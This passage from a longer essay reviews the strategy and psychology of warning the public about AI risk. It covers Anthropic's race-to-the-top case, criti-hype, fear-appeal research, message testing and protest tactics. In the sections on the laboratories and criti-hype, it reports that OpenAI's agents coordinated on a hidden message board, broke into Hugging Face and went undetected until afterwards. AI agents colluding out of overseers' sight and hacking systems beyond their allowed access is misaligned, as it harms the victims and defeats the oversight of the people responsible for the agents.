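Suppose the chance of disaster is *r* if a careful company stays out. If the company enters, it has a chance *p* of becoming the leader. The chance of disaster is then *s* if the company leads and *r* if it doesn't, plus *d* from the extra competition in either case. The overall chance of disaster if it enters is therefore *ps* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *d*, which is lower than *r* only if *d* < *p*(*r* − *s*).

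With invented figures of 20% for *r*, 10% for *s* and one in three for *p*, entering helps as long as the extra competition adds less than 3.3 percentage points. If the founders have overrated their own care and *s* is 17%, that limit falls to one point. If *s* is 10% and their example also makes rivals more careful, cutting the risk under a rival from 20% to 17%, the limit rises to 5.3 points. Amodei's case depends heavily on this last effect.

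The critics think that *d* is large and that the founders are poor judges of *s*. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the "top". This is a bad trade if, as he believes, even the most careful company's standards are far too low. OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than Google, and Anthropic's wanted to be safer than OpenAI. The founders should also worry that each attempt to provide a trustworthy builder gave the next group a reason to start another company.

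Others deny that AI was coming anyway. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. This is a fair reply to Altman, who wrote that stopping AI was "almost definitely not" possible before anyone had seriously tried. But it doesn't show that an attempt in 2015, when few politicians had heard of the problem, would have succeeded.

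Evidence about timing would help settle *d*. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google and others had hurried out competitors. This suggests that OpenAI brought forward public use and investment. It is unclear by how much, because Google or another company might have released something similar a year later. Budgets and internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would show what rivals intended before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic, by its own account, had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. That counts in its favour, but it joined the competition the next year.

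It is unclear whether Anthropic caused its rivals to adopt safety practices, as Amodei's theory of a race to the top claims. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, OpenAI published a comparable one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits the theory, but the British government was pressing all three companies for safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so the other two might have written theirs without Anthropic. Amodei also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. So far this is one executive's impression, though records from the other companies could confirm it.

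None of this evidence would show how many researchers took up safety work because of the same warnings. Without the warnings, general AI might have arrived later, but the people who built it might have given no thought to its dangers.

### The laboratories ask to slow down

Part of the founders' case was that careful builders would hold back when it mattered. In September 2026 several of them said that time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt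 at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the responses. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, replied that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

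Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. If he is right, little was lost by building until now. But the competition that makes slowing down so hard in 2026 also grew in those years, and his company contributed to it.

Either side could read the call as support. Leaders who had never worried about AI would probably not have made it, yet it might not have been necessary if fewer companies had joined the race. A better test is whether a company slows down when doing so means losing the lead. OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks that summer, a real but small sacrifice. By November, Amodei reported, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he was proposing legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could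 improve itself. He still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable.

Governments can also take up the promise and drop the warning. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* relates this to a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between two players whose choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that there is a prize. The larger the advantage seems, the less room there is for an agreement. When the leader would pause but the laggard would sprint to catch up, the way out is for the laggard to fear a catastrophe more, which cutting off its chips doesn't achieve. If the model is right, an advocate who convinces a government of AI's power but not of its danger makes a race more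 likely.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks. The critic accepts a company's account of what its product can do, but calls the result terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects this with Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray", the overblown claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta controls minds are repeating a claim that Meta would like investors to believe.

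Warnings about a technology sometimes repeat its sellers' exaggerated claims. After the 2016 American election, many critics warned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters by using psychological profiles built from Facebook data. The company made the same claim to sell its services. Britain's Information Commissioner later found that its methods were mostly well known and widely available. People's data had been misused, but there was little evidence that the company had extraordinary powers of persuasion.

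Some people now have the same suspicion about warnings of AI risk. Vice introduced an interview with Vinsel by saying that people tell you these technologies could ruin us all "when they're selling something". Shortly before Amodei's September essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that laboratories were stressing security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down.

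A seller's claim can still be true. Einstein's letter described a weapon that existed within six years. The break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence about AI than any company's announcement, because OpenAI did not plan it, and no company would choose to lose control of a product to advertise it. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI detected it only after the hack. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the independence of METR, which investigated the incident, because METR's funder has links to Anthropic, but accepts that the agents worked together to hack the site. The incident confirms that the models can hack, but not the claims laboratories make about curing diseases.

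Vinsel has another complaint, which applies even when a technology's capabilities are real. In a 2024 essay, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he argued that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study whatever is newest and most hyped, even if hardly anyone uses it yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that headlines about extinction distract the public from current harms, but they did not study how researchers choose their subjects.

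## Fear, strangeness and bad first impressions

Altman and Musk found warnings about AI interesting enough to start a company. Many other listeners find the subject too frightening or too strange to think about for long. They may understand the warning and still dismiss it, or decide after one bad encounter that they don't need to hear it again. Psychologists have studied these reactions for decades, mostly with messages about health and the climate. Since 2023, a few researchers have tested messages about AI.

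### How a frightening message is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. In an experiment published in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students one of three lectures on looking after their teeth. The most frightening lecture worried the students most but changed their habits least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to such messages: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

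Other experiments found that more fear produced more change. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results. In this model, a listener first judges how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, which is their belief that something can be done about the threat and that they can help do it. Listeners with high efficacy act to control the danger, while those with low efficacy control their fear instead, by denying the threat or refusing to think about it (Witte, 1995, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*).

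Making the threat more vivid can therefore help with one listener and do harm with another. Columbia University's *The Extended Parallel Process Model* gives the example of seat belts, which suit a fear appeal well. A driver who is afraid of crashing can put one on in two seconds, and the belt works whether or not anyone else wears one.

Extinction from AI is close to the opposite case. The threat could hardly be more severe, and a listener can do almost nothing about it alone. Writing to a legislator or joining a campaign helps only if many other people do the same and governments then respond. Witte's model implies that if an advocate describes the threat without offering an effective response, some of the audience will probably avoid thinking about it.

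### How well the model holds up

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw such a message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that did not (0.43 against 0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals did harm on average.

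This supports only part of Witte's model. Efficacy helped, as she predicted. But under her model a serious threat with no remedy should lead to denial, and messages without advice also did some good. One possible reason is that many of the experiments concerned familiar dangers such as smoking. Smokers already know, without being told, that quitting lowers their risk of lung cancer. If so, the results are less reassuring for people warning about a new danger with no familiar remedy.

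Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2013, using stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and six qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are few for a general rule, but they test the model more directly than a much larger number of studies that measured something else.

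Researchers and institutions still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Part of the disagreement is about which outcome counts. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many did.

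An average can also hide how the people who matter most reacted. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, which discusses how to build support for childhood vaccination, warns that defensive reactions may be most common among those most at risk. A campaign about AI would have a similar problem if it slightly worried a million people but put off a few hundred engineers who build the systems.

### Dire warnings about the climate

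People who think advocates should avoid frightening the public often cite a study of climate messages by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011). In the study, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after reading the dire version. Feinberg and Willer argue that the idea of innocent children suffering contradicted this belief, and that the students found it easier to doubt the science than to give the belief up.

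The study was small, and its two endings differed in tone and content. People who got the hopeful ending also read that something could be done, so the result may have as much to do with their belief that action could help as with their belief in a just world. Feinberg and Willer ran a second experiment, with only 45 participants, in which they tried to strengthen people's belief in a just world before showing them a frightening video.

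Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They compared eleven ways of encouraging people to take climate change seriously, including making them feel bad by describing its consequences. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious task in which people checked rows of numbers to fund the planting of real trees.

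The gloomy message increased information sharing by 12.1%, the most of any of the eleven approaches. Other approaches did better on belief and policy support, but none had a large effect. The largest increases were 2.3% for belief and 2.6% for policy support. No approach persuaded people to plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, led people to plant fewer. Fatigue may partly explain this, since participants who had just spent time on one exercise may have had less patience for the next.

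Based on this experiment, a frightening message suits a campaign that needs attention but may do slight harm to one that needs people to make an effort. An organisation that judges its campaigns by how often people share them wouldn't notice that harm.

### Correction backfire

The evidence for claims about correction, pressure and first impressions differs greatly. People who worry about putting listeners off often combine these three claims when they say that arguing with listeners only makes them hold their views more firmly.

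Correction backfire, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, became famous through Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's 2010 paper "When Corrections Fail". American students read a news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some then read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who didn't. The result was fragile from the start, because conservatives as a whole did not react this way when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with different wording.

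Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants. They reported in 2019 that none had produced the effect, even on the divisive issues where it seemed most likely. A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that the effect rarely replicates and that unreliable questions may explain many of the reported cases. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that it is rare, and that false beliefs last mainly because the effects of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims. An advocate who hears someone repeat the story about Facebook's chatbots can correct it without much fear of making things worse.

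Correcting a false belief can still set back the advocate's goal. In 2014 Nyhan and colleagues tested messages about the measles vaccine on 1,759 American parents. Telling parents that the vaccine does not cause autism made them less likely to believe that it does. But it also made the parents most hostile to vaccines less likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. They may have accepted the fact and then thought of other reasons to refuse. Trying to frighten parents also backfired. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that, in the same study, images of sick children increased belief in the false link with autism, although nobody had mentioned autism to the parents who saw them.

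### Reactance

Reactance is the resentment people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to decide. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. People can feel reactance when they hold no false belief and no one is correcting them, and even when they agree with what the speaker wants.

In 1976, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested whether stern prohibitions provoke defiance by putting signs in college toilets. Some signs politely asked people not to write on the walls, and others forbade it under any circumstances. The stern signs attracted more graffiti, especially when they carried the name of a senior official. Christopher Carpenter reviewed 42 studies in 2013 and found that people are more likely to agree to a request if they are told they are free to refuse. Many of these were small requests made face to face, such as asking a stranger for bus fare,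 so the benefit may be smaller when an advocate asks people to change their worldview.

Reactance is also one way fear appeals can fail. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, which reports a trial of warnings about heavy drinking, describes reactance as how people control their fear in Witte's model. Someone who can do nothing about a threat may find relief in anger at the person who brought it up.

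Advocates who warn about AI are especially likely to provoke reactance when they say that only a fool could disagree, or that the listener must act before it is too late. They can remove such phrases without making the danger sound smaller. Advocates disagree about how bluntly to describe the danger itself. Listeners may also object to the kind of person they think an activist is, however politely the activist speaks.

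### Idea inoculation

Idea inoculation is the claim that hearing a weak version of an argument makes people resist the strong version later. Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, popularised the term among people who worry about AI. Suppose someone first hears about AI risk from a friend who explains it badly, and they conclude that the argument is silly. When they later hear a better explanation, they stop listening because they think they already know the argument.

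The name comes from inoculation theory, which is well supported but is about protecting beliefs people already hold. In the early 1960s William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read weak arguments against the belief together with rebuttals, and later read a stronger attack. They held on to the belief better than people who had read only arguments in its favour. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests in 2010 and found that inoculation protected people better than supportive arguments or no preparation. Researchers have since used inoculation against misinformation, for example with short videos that teach people to spot manipulative techniques.

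McGuire gave his participants the rebuttal, though, while the listener at the party has to supply one. The party resembles McGuire's procedure if a sceptical guest rebuts the friend's argument, but if everyone shrugs and changes the subject, we can't infer much from his experiments about what happens next. McGuire was also trying to protect beliefs that people already held, and most people have no firm view of AI risk.

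Philip Fernbach and colleagues showed in 2011 that people who receive one weak piece of evidence for an outcome sometimes judge it less likely than people who receive none, perhaps because they assume that the speaker would have mentioned something better. A bad argument could therefore do harm by itself. But many experiments have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before, which would make even a clumsy first mention useful.

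Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) gave students arguments for a new university exam, telling some that the arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Students who resisted arguments they thought were strong became more certain of their original view and harder to persuade afterwards. Students who resisted arguments they thought were weak did not. This counts against the simplest version of idea inoculation, in which any bad argument protects people against a good one. It suggests that a poor argument is dangerous when listeners believe it is the best the advocates have. A poor argument from a famous expert may therefore do more harm than one from an obviously confused friend.

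Nobody appears to have tested directly whether weak advocacy inoculates people against a good cause. The experiment would be fairly cheap. One group would read a poor argument for taking AI risk seriously, a second would read the same argument with a rebuttal, and a third would read about something else. A week later, all three would read a good argument. If the first group ended up less persuaded than the third, that would be the first real support for idea inoculation. Until someone runs the experiment, the worry is plausible but isn't a good reason to tell an enthusiastic beginner to keep quiet.

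### Tests of messages about AI risk

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that informs the public about such risks, ran some of the earliest tests of messages about AI risk. It asked Americans and Dutch people which events were most likely to cause human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. Many then added AI to their answers. This shows that they understood the item but not that it worried them, because someone who has just read that AI could cause extinction is likely to mention it a minute later either way. The surveys are more useful as a record of public opinion at the time. The share of Americans who named AI without prompting rose from about 7% to 12% between the winter and spring of 2023.

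Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts as part of a survey that took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and 2% said they were less concerned, while 81% said they had become more supportive of regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. The answers offered included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family.

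A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest of Wilson's four texts, and an explanation of how machines might pursue goals too literally scored lowest. With only 25 readers for each text, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the ranking is worth testing again because many technical people find the lowest-scoring argument the most convincing.

As part of a larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One article warned that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and called for immediate action. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data on views about society were about 147,000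 times more likely if the reading had an effect than if it had none, which is very strong evidence that views changed but doesn't show by how much.

The articles did not clearly change whether readers thought humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the argument about extinction. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, so a real change may have been hard to see. The same problem weakens the result about safety testing, since the later questions may have prompted more doubt. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, and comparing the two groups would have helped to settle this. However, Hou and colleagues analyzed only the changes among the 97 people who read the articles.

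The study of those 718 people was designed to test whether describing AI as "thinking" or "deciding" misleads the public, as critics often complain. Half of the neutral texts used such language and the others avoided it, but the wording made little or no difference to readers' views. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it makes the machine sound human, at least after one reading.

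Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are a better guide than any of these because they had a control group. On average, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. If people dealt with frightening news by denying it, they should have rated it as less capable. This is evidence against widespread denial, although an average can't rule out denial by a minority.

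Hoes and Gilardi also found some signs that headlines about extinction increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In their first study, this belief rose by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, it rose by 0.12 points, which was too small to be convincing after they allowed for the number of tests.

Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a study in which AI researchers and engineers read one of four texts, including an excerpt from the Bill Joy essay that had alarmed people about nanotechnology in 2000. The comparison text was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant for any text. Readers found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the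 most convincing. One reader complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The survey concludes that the experts' worldviews are robust and that people may become defensive. That is possible, but only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, leaving about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a change large enough to matter. It is also hard to know why the other 24 stopped. If some of them gave up because the text annoyed them, the results are missing reactions that the survey needed to record.

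The same thing may have happened at the Harvard talk in March 2026. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. Among those who answered both, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Some of the missing 40 probably left for unrelated reasons, but if most left because they disliked the talk, it may have put off more people than it persuaded. Kestin and Soares also report that people became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known little about the subject. This is not necessarily a good sign, since after an hour's discussion newcomers had little else to compare the talk with.

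### Concrete harms and catastrophe

If extinction is too strange and remote to hold people's attention, advocates could talk about more immediate concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 American adults (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

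Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Wording could matter a great deal. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the score of its whole theme. Only three messages were about existential risk, so better writing might have raised that theme's score.

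Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an apparent counterexample because it alarmed a large American audience. They respond that the danger did not seem abstract to many viewers, who remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is a reasonable explanation, but it also suggests that a catastrophe can come to seem concrete. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an advocate can describe AI agents escaping human control as something that has already happened on a small scale.

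The low ranking is probably real, since extinction also came last in the British trial by Social Change Lab, which used a different method. But neither ranking shows whether a message does good or harm. Suppose that, out of 100 people, a message about jobs would move 30 to sign a petition, one about children 25 and one about extinction 10. People who had to choose between the messages would keep picking extinction as the weakest, even though it gained ten signatures and lost none. Similarly, one of the 18 messages would have come first even if none of them had any effect.

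People's choices in a survey may also differ from what they do. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility. In Witte's terms, these people have found something they can do about the danger, but it doesn't help the campaign. The message about jobs might do best in every survey comparison and still mainly lead people to retrain.

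More broadly, the paper argues that people who demand action on familiar harms will also help to prevent catastrophes. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which governments could later use against greater dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this anger could just as easily end with age limits and parental controls. An age limit would satisfy many worried parents but do nothing about a system that can break into other companies' computers. Advocates who rely on anger about familiar harms will have to persuade their supporters again when preventing catastrophes requires different laws.

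Listeners may also feel tricked if they later learn that a campaign was really worried about extinction and talked about jobs only because warnings about extinction tested badly. None of these experiments measured that reaction.

### How long a first impression lasts

Nearly all the AI studies measured opinions within minutes of the message. Whether such changes last depends on what caused them. The Democrats who chatted with a bot about Republicans lost most of their new warmth within a week. But when Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2018) gave people newspaper opinion articles on policies such as transport and taxation, the articles' effect on readers' views was still detectable a month later. An article contains reasons, which people may remember after the feeling has gone. This suggests that advocates who explain their case at length may have a more lasting effect, and that five alarming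 headlines will have little.

A lasting change in one person's answers may still not affect policy. Outside an experiment, people choose what to read, hear opposing arguments and talk to friends who think the subject is ridiculous. The most common response to a strange or frightening message is to stop reading, and a survey that pays people to finish an article prevents that.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) studied what happens when people read one side of an argument and then, some time later, the other. Most people gave more weight to the side they had read last, because the effect of the first message had faded. A bad introduction to an idea may therefore be fairly easy to repair among the general public. But people who had formed a considered opinion as they read tended to stick with the first message and discount the second. If this holds for AI risk, a poor first argument will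 do the most lasting damage among careful readers, who probably include many of the researchers and officials advocates most need to persuade.

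## Blame, protest and party politics

Some people reject a warning because of who gives it or who gets blamed. An engineer may find an argument about AI plausible but resent hearing that her work endangers everyone. A voter may agree with protesters but not want to be mistaken for one. He may also stop supporting a cause when the other party takes it up.

### Persuading the people who build AI

A safer design does no good unless developers use it. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, distinguished two ways to encourage this in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017). Extrinsic measures come from outside the profession and include rewards, penalties, and rules that require or forbid certain designs. Intrinsic measures make researchers themselves want to build beneficial systems. Baum thought intrinsic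 measures were at least as important, although most proposals at the time were extrinsic.

Baum's main reason is that a rule's success depends on how people react to it. Dog owners mostly obey laws that tell them to clean up after their dogs, even though hardly anyone enforces those laws. Other rules provoke resistance. He mentions a belief that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning by turning the act into a protest against censorship.

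The flag example is a guess, but field evidence suggests that a penalty can make behaviour worse. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six of ten Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they did not fall again when the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to treat extra time as something they could buy. An AI company might likewise treat a fine for skipping safety tests as the price of skipping them.

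Baum points out that penalties have a further weakness against a catastrophic AI, because no penalty could make up for the damage and there might be nobody left to impose it. Regulators would have to act while the system was still being designed, when they would know little except what researchers told them, and researchers who feel accused have less reason to be open.

Baum's intrinsic measures include building social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and stigmatizing AI that doesn't benefit society. He took his examples from better-studied subjects such as environmental protection, and nobody had tested these suggestions on AI researchers.

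Stigma seems the most likely of these tactics to backfire. It works best on someone whose colleagues already share the disapproval, because he risks losing their respect. If only outsiders disapprove, his colleagues may defend him. Bystanders who hear ordinary engineers called wicked may also well decide that the accuser is being unreasonable.

A respected messenger carries less risk. The AI researchers in the small survey described earlier found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing, as Baum would expect. Insiders are also hard to dismiss as enemies of technology. Around the end of 2015, Robert Atkinson, president of an American technology think tank, attributed concern about AI to "Luddite-induced paranoia". The Future of Life Institute's *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* replied that thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters expressing that concern.

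People who build a technology can look suspicious when they warn about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, who did not agree on what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that one of them compared the situation to the three largest oil companies all having founders who were deeply worried about climate change. Another, Richard Ngo, said outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the movement's stated motives when these lead to the same actions as seeking power would.

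Researchers worried about long-term dangers were also quarrelling with those worried about present harms. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed that the two groups unite against a third view, that AI is worth building for its own sake. As an example, Baum rewrote a newspaper article by the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who had called talk of an existential threat a distraction from discrimination and inequality. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph, and the existential threat is listed as a problem alongside discrimination. This might end one quarrel, but it moves the blame onto researchers who work on AI out of curiosity, and Baum's earlier paper had been about how to win such people over.

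### Stereotypes of activists

People who agree with a cause may still be reluctant to join those who campaign for it. Nadia Bashir and colleagues investigated this in 2013 in three pilot studies and five main ones, summarised in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014). Canadian and American participants described typical feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic.

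In one of the main studies, students read about a feminist who either went to rallies or raised money through social events. They then all read the same article, supposedly by her, on the obstacles women face. Students who thought a rally-goer had written it were less inclined to do anything for women's rights. Similarly, in a study of 140 Americans, participants found a militant environmentalist less persuasive than a non-militant one, partly because they did not want to associate with him.

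The two feminists differed in their actions as well as in how closely they fitted the stereotype, so the students may just have disliked rallies. Bashir's team did find that students who saw more of the stereotype in the author intended to do less. But this is a correlation between answers on the same questionnaire, and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Stereotypes of activists also vary, and some are positive, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

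AI campaigners have no fixed public image yet, but one may be forming. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer estimated the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER" (GPUs are the chips that run AI). A parent who agreed with every demand might still have felt out of place. If Bashir is right, the sign could have put her off the demands as well.

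### Disruptive protest

Activists may turn to disruptive protest when polite methods don't get attention. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on protests that people see as harmful or highly disruptive. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Participants thought the tactics were immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

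Sympathisers reacted much like everyone else. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of an anti-abortion group when they read that it had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals likewise became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who had stopped cars heading to one of his campaign events. Activists do not seem to expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally thought such tactics would increase popular support.

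James Ozden founded Social Change Lab, the group behind the British trial of messages about AI. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he objects that the experiments showed every participant a protest, whereas most people outside the laboratory never hear about a quiet one. He accepts that a radical action may win less support per viewer, but thinks its much larger audience can make up for this.

A larger audience helps only if a blockade wins more supporters than no protest would. Comparing two protests can't show whether it does, just as ranking messages about AI couldn't show whether any of them worked better than silence. Suppose a march wins three supporters for every hundred people who hear of it, and a blockade wins one. The blockade wins more supporters in total if its audience is more than three times as large. But if the blockade loses one supporter per hundred, it loses ten times as many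 when its audience is ten times as large.

### When radicals help moderates

A movement's extreme wing can also change how people see its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches, and others that it used radical tactics, such as dousing delivery trucks with the blood of slaughtered animals. The group's stated goal also varied between better conditions on farms and a complete end to eating animals. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held demonstrations with singing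 and speeches. The second experiment used climate groups.

| Average support (each experiment had its own scale) | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: the second, moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of guilt by association. In the climate experiment, radical tactics also made participants more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend one of its events. The radicals' goal mattered much less than their tactics. In the animal rights experiment, a radical goal made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group but did not reliably increase their support for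 it.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because *The activist's dilemma* measured support for the groups that used extreme tactics, while the later experiments measured support for moderate groups in the same movement. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they increased support for the moderate group. That could be worthwhile if the moderates are the ones negotiating with legislators. But the drop in support for the cause in five of the 2020 experiments suggests that people may support a moderate group more while supporting its cause less.

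Contrast also requires an audience that can tell the groups apart. Simpson and colleagues showed participants two groups with different names and methods, one right after the other, and acknowledge that this may have favoured a positive effect. People who hear about the radicals months before the moderates may remember only that some activists threw blood at trucks. Opponents can also add to the confusion by treating the groups as one.

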